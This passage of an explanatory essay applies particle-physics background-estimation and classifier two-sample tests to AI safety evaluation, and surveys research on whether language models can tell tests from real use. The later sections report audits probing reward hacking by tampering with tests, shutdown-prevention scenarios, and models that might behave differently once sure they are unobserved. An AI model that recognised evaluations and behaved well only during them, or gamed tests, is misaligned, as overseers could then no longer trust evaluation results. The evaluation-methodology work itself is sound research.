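| Four-tag events | 22,053 | 28,980 |

In a real search, three of the cells contain almost only background. The fourth contains background plus an unknown number of Higgs pairs, so its background has to be estimated from the other three.

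### A rule that only counts

The simplest estimate uses nothing but the counts. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of three-tag events in the control and signal regions, and $N_C$ is the number of four-tag events in the control region, the background in the fourth cell should be about

$$N_D \approx \frac{N_B\,N_C}{N_A}.$$

For the simulated events, this gives 201,568 × 22,053 / 159,427, or about 27,900. The true count was 28,980, so the estimate was within 4% of it.

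Physicists call this the ABCD method, after the labels of the cells. Yi, Alison and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Search for New Physics in the Presence of Imperfect Background*, compare it to how ecologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. The method requires the rows and columns of the table to be independent. Its estimate is wrong if four-tag background events are more or less likely than three-tag events to fall in the signal region, just as the ecologists' estimate is wrong if marked animals have learned to avoid the traps. *Improved Extrapolation Methods of Data-driven Background Estimation in High-Energy Physics* (2019) shows that the size of the error depends on how strongly the two variables are correlated.

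The control region also has to be nearly free of signal. *ABCDisCo* (2020), a paper on automating the method with machine learning, points out that the share of signal events in the control cells has to be small compared with the share in the signal region, which may itself be tiny. Otherwise the rule overestimates the background, and the overestimate could hide a real signal.

### Learning the ratio in one region and using it in the other

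The count rule gives only a total, but physicists also need to know what the background events look like, because they search for Higgs pairs among the most promising events, where background is scarce. Manole and colleagues therefore train a classifier on the control region alone to tell four-tag events (label 1) from three-tag events (label 0). Its odds, $c(x)/(1-c(x))$, estimate how many four-tag events there are for every three-tag event of the same kind.

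They then run this classifier on the three-tag events in the signal region, which it has never seen, and count each event as many times as its odds indicate. The estimated background in any part $A$ of the signal region is

$$\hat B(A) = \sum_{i\,\in\,A} \frac{c(x_i)}{1-c(x_i)},$$

where the sum covers the three-tag events in $A$. This formula has no correction for sample sizes, unlike the weights for an evaluation set, because the physicists want a number of events and not a ratio of densities. The odds therefore combine two things: how four-tag events differ in kind from three-tag events, and how many of them there are overall.

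The method depends on what Manole and colleagues call Assumption 1, which has two parts. *Correct specification* means that some setting of the classifier's parameters gives the true probability for every event in both regions. A logistic regression on total energy, for example, can only represent log odds that change linearly with energy, so if the true log odds follow a curve, no setting is right. *Generalisation* means that the setting that fits best in the control region is the true one, so it's right in the signal region too.

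A more flexible network is more likely to be able to represent the true function, but it can also represent many functions that agree in the control region and disagree in the signal region. The control data can't distinguish between these functions, so which one the network learns depends on its design and on chance during training. Manole and colleagues narrow the options by building in facts that hold in both regions. Rotating an event around the beam doesn't change its physics, so they train the network on randomly rotated events. They also design the network to process jets in pairs, as two Higgs bosons would produce them.

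Physicists at ATLAS, the collider's other general-purpose detector, measure part of the variation in weights that the control data still allow. In *Search for resonant pair production of Higgs bosons* (2022), they train many networks on the control region and take the median of their weights for each event. In *Search for nonresonant pair production of Higgs bosons* (2023), they use the spread of the resulting predictions as one of the uncertainties. An evaluator could likewise train many domain classifiers and compare the weights they give each input. If the weights for an input differ widely, the control data probably don't determine its weight. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, since networks of the same design may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

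Nobody can check Assumption 1 directly in a real search. Physicists avoid looking at the four-tag events in the signal region until they have finalized their method, so that they don't adjust it towards a result they like. Even after they look, an excess of events could mean either that Higgs pairs exist there or that the ratio is wrong. Manole and colleagues say the assumption is hard to quantify and verify, although all the recent searches they cite in this channel relied on some version of it.

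### A second method with a different assumption

The classifier method learns how four-tag events differ from three-tag events in the control region and assumes the difference is the same in the signal region. Manole and colleagues couldn't test this assumption, so they developed another method that doesn't need it and compared the results. The new method learns how signal-region events differ from control-region events in the three-tag sample and assumes this difference is the same in the four-tag sample.

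The method uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, like moving a pile of earth into a hole of a different shape. The distance between two events depends on how much energy has to move between jets, and how far, to turn one event into the other. The method matches three-tag events in the control region with three-tag events in the signal region so that the total distance is as small as possible. It then moves the four-tag control events in the same way and takes the result as the four-tag background.

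The original matching did not include the four-tag events, so the researchers tried two ways to add them. The first finds the most similar three-tag control events and uses their matches. The second, a hybrid, uses the classifier to weight the three-tag control events so that they resemble four-tag events, and then moves them. The hybrid uses the classifier only in the region where it was trained. Both methods predict only the shape of the background and take its total from the count rule.

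To judge the methods, the researchers simulated a much larger four-tag sample without Higgs pairs and treated it as the truth. They then trained new classifiers to distinguish each predicted background from this sample in the signal region. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the classifier could not tell the two apart. Uncorrected three-tag events gave an AUC of 0.584. All the corrected backgrounds came substantially closer to 0.5, but none reached it. The classifier method did best, and the hybrid was a close second. The nearest-neighbour versions did less well, with either a worse AUC or a wider uncertainty.

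The ranking may be biased toward the classifier method, because the classifiers used for judging had the same design as the one that produced that method's weights. The researchers chose that design because it matches the network planned for the final Higgs pair search, so it should be sensitive to the errors that matter most. They also warn that an AUC for the whole region can hide an error in the small part where Higgs pairs are most likely. For that part, they compared the predicted and true counts directly and found that all the methods gave similar and fairly accurate results.

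The classifier and the hybrid also gave similar weights to individual events, which Manole and colleagues take as informal evidence that both assumptions hold in this simulation. The agreement tests extrapolation, since the hybrid never uses the classifier outside the control region. It's less informative about the classifier itself, because both methods use its odds and would share many of its errors. A simulation also can't show that the assumptions hold for real collisions. Manole and colleagues leave open how to put a margin of error on any of the estimates.

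CMS now does something similar with real data. In *Improved results on Higgs boson pair production in the 4b final state*, it analysed its recent collisions in two ways, with different background estimates, and treated the consistency of the two results as support for both. A comparable check for an AI evaluation would require a second way to estimate the missing inputs, without depending on the same classifier.

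### When the classifier compares the regions themselves

One could instead train a classifier to tell the control region from the signal region. Its odds would be weights that make control events resemble signal-region events. Nachman and Thaler (2021) mention this in *Neural Conditional Reweighting* as one of several uses of reweighting in physics.

This fails if the classifier has access to the variable that defines the regions. Manole and colleagues define theirs by mass, and no event belongs to both regions, so a classifier that can calculate the mass will separate them perfectly. It would give every control event a probability of 0 of belonging to the signal region, and therefore a weight of 0. A weighted average would then require dividing 0 by 0. A real network never outputs exactly 0, so the software would still return a number, but that number would depend mostly on the few control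 events about which the network was least certain.

Removing the mass from the inputs may not help. In *Converting sWeights to Probabilities with Density Ratios*, Glazier and Tyson (2024) use classifiers for a related purpose, separating signal from background, and advise against training them on the variable that distinguishes the two. The technique they build on requires that variable to be independent of the others. In the Higgs search it isn't, because the energies and angles of the jets determine the mass. Prompts have the same problem, since even if an evaluator deletes the label "high-stakes" from every input, the embedding of a request to transfer someone's savings will still encode what the request is about.

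Nachman and Thaler propose *conditional reweighting*, which compares two data sets separately at each value of a chosen variable. Their main example is also a table with a missing cell. Physicists simulate a collision in two steps, first the particles and then the detector's response to them, and each step has a coarse and a precise version. Suppose they have combined the coarse particle simulation with both detector simulations, but the precise particle simulation with only the coarse detector simulation. They want the missing cell, which combines the two precise simulations.

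Let $t$ be a jet's true energy and $x$ the energy the detector measures. If $p$ describes the coarse detector simulation and $q$ the precise one, the conditional ratio is

$$\frac{q(x \mid t)}{p(x \mid t)} = \frac{q(x,t)}{p(x,t)} \times \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

A classifier that receives both $x$ and $t$ gives the joint ratio, and another that receives only $t$ gives the correction. Nachman and Thaler prefer to train a single network with a special loss function, which gives similar results. The conditional ratio is how much more likely the precise simulation is to produce a measurement $x$ for a jet whose true energy is $t$. It doesn't depend on how common jets of that energy are, so physicists can learn it from one set of particles and apply it to another with a different mix of energies.

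In their experiments, ordinary reweighting was more accurate than conditional reweighting when the energy distributions were bell curves that overlapped well, because it is an easier learning problem. They then moved the target energies four standard deviations away from the available ones. Ordinary reweighting failed wherever it had few or no events to weight, but conditional reweighting matched the target closely. The two detector simulations differed in nearly the same way at all energies, so a network that extended this pattern to the target energies was accurate.

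A test with simulated jets was less demanding. The researchers removed a band of energies from the middle of two data sets, and conditional reweighting filled the gap while ordinary reweighting did not. They had no exact target, so they compared the results with ordinary reweighting on a larger sample without the gap. Filling a gap is also safer than going beyond the edge of the data, where the network has data on only one side to constrain its estimate. Requests with higher stakes than any in the logs are beyond the edge. Nachman and Thaler call for careful validation whenever the method extrapolates.

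### Practising on regions held back

Physicists do this validation with data that resemble the signal region but contain very little signal. *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025) describes these *validation regions* as a key part of any background estimate.

The ATLAS paper *Search for pair production of higgsinos* (2018) reweighted two-tag events to resemble four-tag events. It set aside two validation regions between the signal region and the rest of the control region, relearned the ratio without them, used that ratio to predict the four-tag events there, and compared the prediction with the real events. It included the discrepancy in the uncertainty on the final estimate. The validation regions had to be left out of the training data because otherwise the test would only show that the classifier fits events it has already seen.

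A validation region is always slightly away from the signal region, so physicists have also looked for ways to test the ratio in the signal region itself. In *Search for nonresonant pair production of Higgs bosons*, ATLAS repeated the procedure on separately selected collisions with a negligible number of Higgs pairs, so that it could compare the reweighted events with real four-tag events in the corresponding signal region. In *Search for Higgs boson pair production with one associated vector boson* (2024), CMS ran the whole estimate on fifteen artificial data sets. It made them by mixing real four-tag events in a way that destroys the traces of any signal but preserves the general properties of the background.

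Physicists also test what happens when their samples are less pure than assumed. In *Search for a new heavy scalar resonance decaying into the Higgs boson* (2026), CMS added simulated signal events to test whether signal among the three-tag events would bias the estimate. The added signal was up to five times the strength the search expected to detect. An evaluator could similarly add known high-stakes requests to the ordinary ones and measure how much the weights change.

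Passing these tests doesn't help much if the regions are badly chosen. Yi and colleagues wanted to search for unknown particles, so they couldn't use a known mass to define a signal region. They could select the events with the highest ratio of four-tag to three-tag density, since a concentration of signal would raise it, but this removes the highest ratios from the classifier's training data. The classifier then doesn't predict such high ratios in the signal region. In simulations without any signal, it was accurate in the control region and wrong in the signal region, with larger errors for the events with the highest ratios.

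Their remedy was to look for sharp local peaks in the ratio instead of high values. They add random noise to the network's internal representation of each event to blur narrow features in the ratio, then divide the original ratio by the blurred one. A broad difference between three-tag and four-tag background mostly cancels, but a narrow cluster of signal events stands out. Both regions then contain a wide range of ratios, and the bias shrinks. Their final test also allows for some remaining error in the weights, and it gave seven false alarms in 1,600 simulated experiments without signal. The method works only if the signal is concentrated and the background difference is gradual.

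### The four cells of a safety evaluation

An evaluator can make the same table for a language model. Evaluation inputs replace three-tag events, deployment inputs replace four-tag events, and the columns separate ordinary inputs from high-stakes ones. The numbers here are invented.

| | Ordinary inputs | High-stakes inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set | 2,000 | 400 |
| Deployment | 50,000 | unknown |

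The count rule predicts 50,000 × 400 / 2,000 = 10,000 high-stakes inputs in deployment. If the true number is 50, the rule is wrong by a factor of 200, although it was within 4% in the Higgs simulation.

The difference is in how people collected the samples. The physicists didn't choose three-tag events for their mass, so a similar share of three-tag and four-tag events have masses near 125 GeV. But test designers choose prompts for their danger, and one item in six in this evaluation set is high-stakes, compared with about one input in a thousand in deployment. The designers therefore selected on the variable that defines the columns, which is close to the mistake that Yi and colleagues describe.

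A classifier trained only on ordinary inputs has the same problem. It learns that there are on average 25 deployment inputs for every evaluation input, and it can't learn from those data that the ratio for high-stakes inputs is 0.125. Unless the high-stakes items happen to differ in some other feature that lowers their odds, their weights will again sum to around 10,000.

The density ratio can be split to show what might carry over. Let $s$ be the stakes of an input $x$, either ordinary or high. Then

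$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{dep}}(s)}{P_{\text{eval}}(s)} \times \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x \mid s)}{p_{\text{eval}}(x \mid s)}.$$

The first factor is prevalence, or how much more common inputs with these stakes are in deployment. The second is the conditional ratio that Nachman and Thaler estimate. It compares inputs with the same stakes, so it reflects differences such as length, tone, spelling and formatting. An evaluator might reasonably assume that users write more casually than testers at any stakes, and so apply the conditional ratio from ordinary inputs to high-stakes ones. The evaluator has no similar reason to expect the prevalence factor to be the same for both, because the designers deliberately made it different.

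Suppose that 20% of the ordinary test items are casually written, compared with 80% of ordinary deployment inputs. Casual items then get a weight of 4 and formal ones a weight of 0.25. Of the 400 high-stakes test items, 100 are casual and 300 are formal, and the model fails on 2% of the casual ones and 10% of the formal ones. The raw failure rate on high-stakes items is 8%. The weighted rate is

$$\frac{100 \times 4 \times 0.02 + 300 \times 0.25 \times 0.10}{100 \times 4 + 300 \times 0.25} \approx 3.3\%.$$

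If writing style differs in the same way at high stakes, and the model behaves the same when the stakes are real, 3.3% is the better estimate of how often it fails on a high-stakes request. The expected number of failures also depends on how many such requests there are. It would be about 330 with 10,000 requests, and one or two with 50. The style correction changes the expected number by a factor of about 2.5, while the difference between 50 and 10,000 requests changes it by a factor of 200.

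Even the style assumption could be wrong. Someone in a crisis may not write the way they do when asking for a recipe, and a person planning a serious crime may word the request as carefully as any tester. High-stakes work may also come in a different format, such as a long agentic session with access to payment software, where the style of ordinary chats is a poor guide.

A validation region can partly test whether style weights learned on ordinary inputs also work on high-stakes ones. Suppose the evaluation set also has 300 medium-stakes items, such as questions about medication doses, and the logs contain enough similar requests for a comparison. The evaluator would learn the weights on ordinary inputs only, apply them to the medium-stakes items, and check whether the weighted items resemble the medium-stakes requests in the logs. If they do, it is more plausible that the weights also work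 on high-stakes inputs, though still not certain.

The same data would expose the prevalence error. The count rule predicts 50,000 × 300 / 2,000 = 7,500 medium-stakes requests. If the logs contain only 600, the prediction is too high by a factor of 12.5, and the error will probably be worse at high stakes. *Dark sector searches with the CMS experiment* (2024) describes an "extended ABCD method" that uses intermediate regions to estimate how far the rows and columns depend on each other. If the error grew by another factor of 12.5 between medium and high stakes, the corrected prediction would be 64, close to the true 50. But the error may not grow so regularly, and test designers may have added the most extreme prompts for reasons unrelated to the milder ones.

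Physicists eventually compare the four-tag events in the signal region with the prediction. An evaluator whose logs contain no high-stakes requests can't make such a comparison until after release. Until then, it would be more honest to report the failure rate per high-stakes request separately, and to give the expected number of failures for a range of prevalences, than to multiply the rate by a single prevalence.

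## The case for measuring only how distinguishable the sets are

Reweighting needs a calibrated classifier and an evaluation set that contains some of everything users send. A more cautious evaluator can instead test how well the same classifier separates evaluation inputs from deployment inputs, report the result, and leave the failure rate uncorrected.

The main argument for measuring only separation is that a bad classifier does less damage. In the three-category example, miscalibrated probabilities halved or doubled the estimated failure rate, and nobody could have noticed from the classifier's accuracy. When an evaluator measures only separation, a bad classifier can, apart from chance, only make the two sets look more alike than they are. So if even a crude classifier separates them well, they do differ. The evaluator can then change the test inputs and measure again, as several teams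 have done with tests of language models.

### The classifier two-sample test

A *two-sample test* checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a simple version that uses a classifier.

1. The evaluator pools equal numbers of evaluation inputs (label 0) and deployment inputs (label 1).
2. They shuffle the pool and hold some of it back.
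3. They train the classifier on the rest.
4. They count how often it guesses the label of a held-out input correctly.
5. They compare this accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier has a 50% chance of labeling each input correctly. Its accuracy on $n$ held-out inputs then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of $1/(4n)$. For 200 inputs the standard deviation is 0.035, so an accuracy below about 0.56 is not significant at the usual 5% level. But such a result doesn't show that the sets match, because 200 inputs may be too few to reveal a difference.

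Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the chance that the test detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is $0.5+\varepsilon$ and the significance level is $\alpha$, that chance is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Solving for $n$ gives the number of held-out inputs an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level.

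| True accuracy of the classifier | Held-out inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.79 | about 16 |
| 0.55 | about 620 |
| 0.505 | about 62,000 |

The test works on text when the difference is large. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a very small neural network to tell apart machine-learning papers on different topics, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, the test detected the difference in essentially every trial. When both samples came from the same topic, it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

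Accuracy discards information because it treats a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99 as the same guess. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two weaknesses of the held-out accuracy test: the training items can't contribute to the final statistic, which is a problem for small samples, and a count of correct guesses is a coarse statistic with low power. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes a test that uses the probabilities themselves and loses no information in large samples. The AUC is a compromise that uses the ranking of the inputs but not the exact probabilities. According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review of such tests, the choice of classifier affects the power much more than the choice of statistic.

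A *permutation test* gives a significance level for any of these measures. The evaluator shuffles the labels of the held-out inputs, recalculates the AUC, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If only three of the shuffled AUCs are as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. An evaluator who trains and scores on the same inputs has to retrain the classifier after every shuffle, because a flexible classifier can fit shuffled labels too.

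Overall accuracy can mislead when the samples differ in size. Suppose an evaluator has a million logged conversations and 500 test prompts, with the shares from the three-category example. The logs then contain about 20,000 adversarial prompts and the test set 300, so the most accurate strategy is to guess "deployment" for every input, which detects no difference. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) shows that a classifier that minimises its overall error can fail in this way however large the samples are. The evaluator can fix this by using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on evaluation inputs and the accuracy on deployment inputs, and choosing the cutoff that maximises it.

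### From accuracy to a distance

A significant result says little on its own, because a large enough sample will nearly always reveal some difference. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, therefore also work out how large the difference must at least be. The natural measure for a classifier is the *total variation distance*,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac12 \sum_x \left| p_{\text{dep}}(x) - p_{\text{eval}}(x) \right|.$$

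Total variation distance (TV) is the share of one set that someone would have to replace to make it match the other. In the three-category example, the evaluation set is 60% adversarial prompts, 30% coding and 10% everyday advice, while deployment is 2%, 38% and 60%. The differences are 58, 8 and 50 points, and half their sum is 58, so TV is 0.58. To match deployment, the testers would have to replace 58% of their items, all of them adversarial, with coding and advice requests.

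Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use the link between this distance and classification to judge how closely synthetic data resemble real data. With equal numbers from both sets, the best possible classifier labels each kind of input with whichever set contains more of it. It is wrong about the remainder, so its error rate is

$$\frac12\sum_x \min\{p_{\text{dep}}(x),\,p_{\text{eval}}(x)\} = \frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

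In the example, the smaller shares are 2%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 42%. Half of that is 21%, so the best balanced accuracy is 0.79, which equals $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$.

The best AUC in the same example is 0.86. It is higher than the accuracy because ranking advice above coding also raises the AUC, even though both fall on the deployment side of the cutoff. In general, the best AUC lies between $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$ and $1-(1-\mathrm{TV})^2/2$. The upper limit holds because, at any cutoff, the share of deployment inputs above it exceeds the share of evaluation inputs above it by at most TV.

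Nobody knows whether a trained classifier is the best possible one, so its result gives only a lower bound on the distance. If $A_{\text{eval}}$ and $A_{\text{dep}}$ are its true accuracies on the two sets, then

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge A_{\text{eval}} + A_{\text{dep}} - 1.$$

Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error so that the bound holds at a chosen confidence level. Suppose the classifier recognises 60 of 100 held-out evaluation inputs and 98 of 100 deployment inputs. The simple bound is 0.58, and the bound with 95% confidence is about 0.50. An evaluator could report that at least half of the test set would have to change to match real use, which is easier to interpret than an AUC.

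A low score, by contrast, may only mean that the classifier or its features are poor. If the classifier's only feature is whether a message contains code, which is true of 30% of messages in one set and 38% in the other, its best possible accuracy is 0.54. With 200 held-out inputs, that would usually not be significant, even though the true distance is 0.58. Tao and colleagues suggest treating two sets as similar if no classifier yields a large bound. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how good the search for classifiers was, so an evaluator who reports that two sets are indistinguishable should also report which classifiers and features they tried.

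### Small differences that carry the risk

Suppose 1% of deployment inputs are of a kind that the evaluation set lacks, and the rest match perfectly. TV is 0.01, and the best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.505. An evaluator would need about 62,000 held-out inputs to detect the difference reliably, and might then dismiss it as trivial. Yet those inputs could account for most of the failures, as in the earlier case of one conversation in a thousand.

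A different cutoff can make such differences easier to find. Michel and Näf drew two simulated samples of 10,000 points from the same distribution, except that 1% of the second came from a different one. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, their classifier assigned 4,850 points from the second sample and 4,879 from the first to the second sample, so it appeared useless (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, it assigned only 75 points from the second sample and 13 from the first to the second sample (p = 0.0009). The classifier had learned the difference, but at a cutoff of 0.5 its random guesses about the other 99% hid it.

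*PSA*, an online post about reporting classifier results in alignment research, similarly recommends reporting how many true cases a classifier catches at low false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The recommendation is based on experience in privacy research, where an attack that reveals a secret about one person in a thousand with certainty is serious, but one that does very slightly better than chance on everybody isn't. Both attacks can have the same AUC.

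For a domain classifier, this means finding the cutoff score that only 0.1% of evaluation inputs exceed and counting the deployment inputs above it. In the example with the missing 1%, a perfect classifier would score about 1.1% of deployment inputs above the cutoff, eleven times the share expected by chance. If the same AUC of 0.505 came from a slight difference spread over all inputs, the share would be about 0.11%. This comparison needs a large evaluation set. With 500 prompts, 0.1% is half a prompt, so the evaluator would have to use a less strict cutoff.

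The evaluator should then read the inputs above the cutoff, which may well be the most useful part of the test for safety. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a classifier's individual probabilities show where two distributions differ, which a single distance can't. If the highest-scoring deployment inputs are greetings and spelling mistakes, the gap is probably harmless. If they are requests for advice about overdoses, and the evaluation set has none, the testers know to write some next.

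### Asking a language model which transcript is real

Researchers who test language models for misaligned behaviour have a further reason to measure distinguishability, which is that a model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave well only during the test. Whether models that can tell the difference do behave differently is a separate question. Instead of training a classifier, these researchers often ask a language model whether an input comes from a test or from real use.

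*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), from a project with Anthropic, measures how distinguishable audits run with Petri, an automated auditing tool, are from real use. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the software environment, while another, the target, responds as it would to a customer. A third model, the judge, then ranks two transcripts by realism, one from an audit and one from real use. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic. If the judge can't tell them apart, the win rate should be about 50%.

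In five of Kissane and colleagues' scenarios, the auditor asked the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no correct program could pass. This was to see whether the target would resort to *reward hacking*, here by tampering with the test. The auditor normally has to invent the project, its files and the instructions to the target, but the researchers gave it a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. Across 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Complaints that an audit was "too clean" also became much less common in the judge's reasoning.

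The win rate is closely related to the AUC. If the judge gave each transcript a fixed score and always picked the higher one, the win rate would be exactly 1 minus the AUC. And since no judge can do better than the best AUC, a win rate of $r$ implies

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1-\sqrt{2r},$$

apart from sampling error. The bound falls from 0.70 at a win rate of 4.6% to 0.19 at 32.8%. The distance itself may have fallen much less, because a better judge might still separate the improved audits from real use.

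The reward hacking rate did not change significantly. For an older target, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it rose slightly, with wide error bars. The extra realism may not matter for this behaviour, or the target may still have recognised the improved audits as tests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are at least 99% sure of their situation. Either way, the win rate rose sevenfold without a clear change in the failure rate, so an evaluator can't infer one from the other.

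Realism was harder to achieve when the scenario was alarming. In another audit, the target received warnings that someone was about to shut it down, and it could prevent the shutdown. Using real prompts and tools alone left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding real prompts and tools to the rewrite raised it to only 19.3%.

Kissane and colleagues then had the judge compare real transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 consistently rated harmful conversations from WildChat, the public chat collection, as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. When Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 answered harmful requests from real users, about 1% of their outputs mentioned that they might be in a test.

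A low win rate on a dangerous scenario may therefore reflect the judge's tendency to attribute dangerous requests to testers. The researchers partly corrected for this by including harmful and unusual chats in one of their two comparison sets. An evaluator could go further and compare test inputs only with real inputs of similar stakes, which is the same idea as the conditional ratio in particle physics.

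### Why a judge's answer is not a density ratio

A prompted judge is practical when data are scarce because it receives one transcript from each set and relies on what it already associates with tests, while a trained classifier has to learn from samples of the two sets. Kissane and colleagues had 25 real transcripts in one comparison set and 30 in the other, far too few to train a classifier on long coding sessions. A classifier trained on so few would also learn accidental features, for example that all 25 sessions came from the same person's projects.

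But a judge's idea of realism may have little to do with the actual deployment. Suppose a company runs a companionship app and tests its model on debugging sessions. The judge might rate these sessions as realistic, even though no user has ever brought a debugging problem to the app and their density ratio is therefore zero. It might also label a real user's threat of self-harm an obvious test, even though the app receives many such threats.

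An evaluator also can't convert the judge's answers into weights. An audit transcript that wins 8 of 25 comparisons has a rough rank among the real transcripts, but a rank isn't enough, because classifiers with identical rankings can give very different failure rates. Asking the judge for a score from 0 to 10 doesn't solve this either. When Kissane and colleagues tried it, the scores clustered at the extremes, and the judge confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests.

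Even the ranking can be unstable. In March and April 2026, Menon examined the metric as part of SPAR, a research mentoring programme, using ten new audit transcripts about shutdown and monitoring, ten technical WildChat conversations and a slightly different prompt. Judges favoured whichever transcript came second. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, moving an audit transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With the stronger Opus 4.5, the increase was 7 to 9 points. In one case, Sonnet described a transcript as a constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

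Researchers can cancel the average effect of order by showing every pair in both orders, but Menon found a second discrepancy that this doesn't remove. When the judges scored each transcript on its own, no audit had a higher average score than any real conversation, which implies that audits would win 0% of comparisons. But when the judges compared pairs in both orders, audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet as judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus. Menon leaves open whether scoring transcripts individually or comparing them in pairs better reflects the awareness that matters.

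The theory of two-sample tests suggests that the method that separates the two sets better is more informative about how different they are, because every method gives only a lower bound on the difference. Here, that method is individual scoring. Sonnet 4.5 evidently could tell these audits from real conversations, but did so unreliably when shown them in pairs. With only five audits per scenario, this is weak evidence about other material, but it does suggest that a win rate near 50% from a single judge and prompt is little reassurance that the sets are similar.

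The two judges also differed widely. Menon ran a small pilot with audits built from Kissane and colleagues' library of real material. Opus 4.5 never judged an audit to be real in 50 comparisons, even with the audit in the favoured second position. An audit that passes with one model as judge may fail with the next, so researchers have to measure again whenever a more capable model appears.

### OpenAI's detector and discriminator

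OpenAI has far more real transcripts to compare with. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own conversations and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. The transcripts came from about 300,000 real conversations, 224,000 replayed ones (in which the model answers a real user's message again), and six collections of traditional evaluations.

| Transcripts | Share that the detector classified as tests |
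|---|---|
| Traditional evaluations, depending on the collection | 98.9% to 100% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |

Subtracting the rate at which the detector flags real conversations from the rate at which it flags evaluations gives a lower bound on the distance, which is at least 0.93 for each of the six collections. The collections included public and private tests, mathematics questions and coding tasks, so the result doesn't depend on one badly designed set. But the detector's reasoning relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Some of these signs probably have no effect on safety failures. The false alarms were often conversations in which users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

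The detector also identified tests that the model hadn't remarked on while taking them. It classified as tests all of the roughly 3,000 transcripts from SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks. A monitor of the model's reasoning found none in which the model explicitly considered that it was in an alignment test, whereas such reasoning appeared in 26.8% of transcripts from evaluations designed to provoke scheming. An evaluator who counts only spontaneous remarks will therefore underestimate how recognisable a test is.

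The difference between real and replayed conversations is 0.26 percentage points. With samples this large, that is about four standard errors if the conversations are independent, so it is statistically significant but far too small to matter. The small difference doesn't prove that replayed conversations are indistinguishable from real ones, because the detector checked for signs of a test, not of a replay.

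In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues looked directly for signs of simulation. They used coding sessions by OpenAI employees in which the model had worked with tools such as a command line. Since an unreleased model should not act on live systems, another model simulated the tools' responses. A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 received the beginning of a session and two versions of what followed, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one.

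At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a stricter test than comparing two unrelated transcripts. Both versions share the same user, project and task, so the discriminator can't rely on the topic. Williams and colleagues also alternated between improving the simulator and strengthening the discriminator over eight rounds. Still, 49.5% shows only that this discriminator, with its final prompt, could not tell the two apart. A classifier trained on many thousands of pairs might find patterns that a prompted model misses.

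### Later results on newer models

Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the win-rate measurement on newer models and tried two ways of improving the win rate. In *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, one instance of the target model criticises them, and another picks the one that looks most like real use. The second technique runs the target inside the harness of a real coding product, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those of actual users. The target model also served as the judge, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what that model can recognise.

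| Target and judge | All scenarios: standard audit → critique refinement | Coding scenarios: standard audit → real harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |

Both techniques helped with every model in the table, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised well over 90% of the audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard such figures as close to an upper limit on evaluation awareness, because the judge knows that one transcript is a test and the other is real, and can compare them. A model in the middle of a task has neither advantage. How often it spontaneously mentions being tested gives a lower limit, since it may suspect a test without saying so.

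In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) came much closer to 50% by starting from real coding sessions. They cut public sessions off partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three more exchanges, steering towards a situation where a coding model might exceed its instructions. These audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 29% for audits on the same three themes that the auditor built from scratch.

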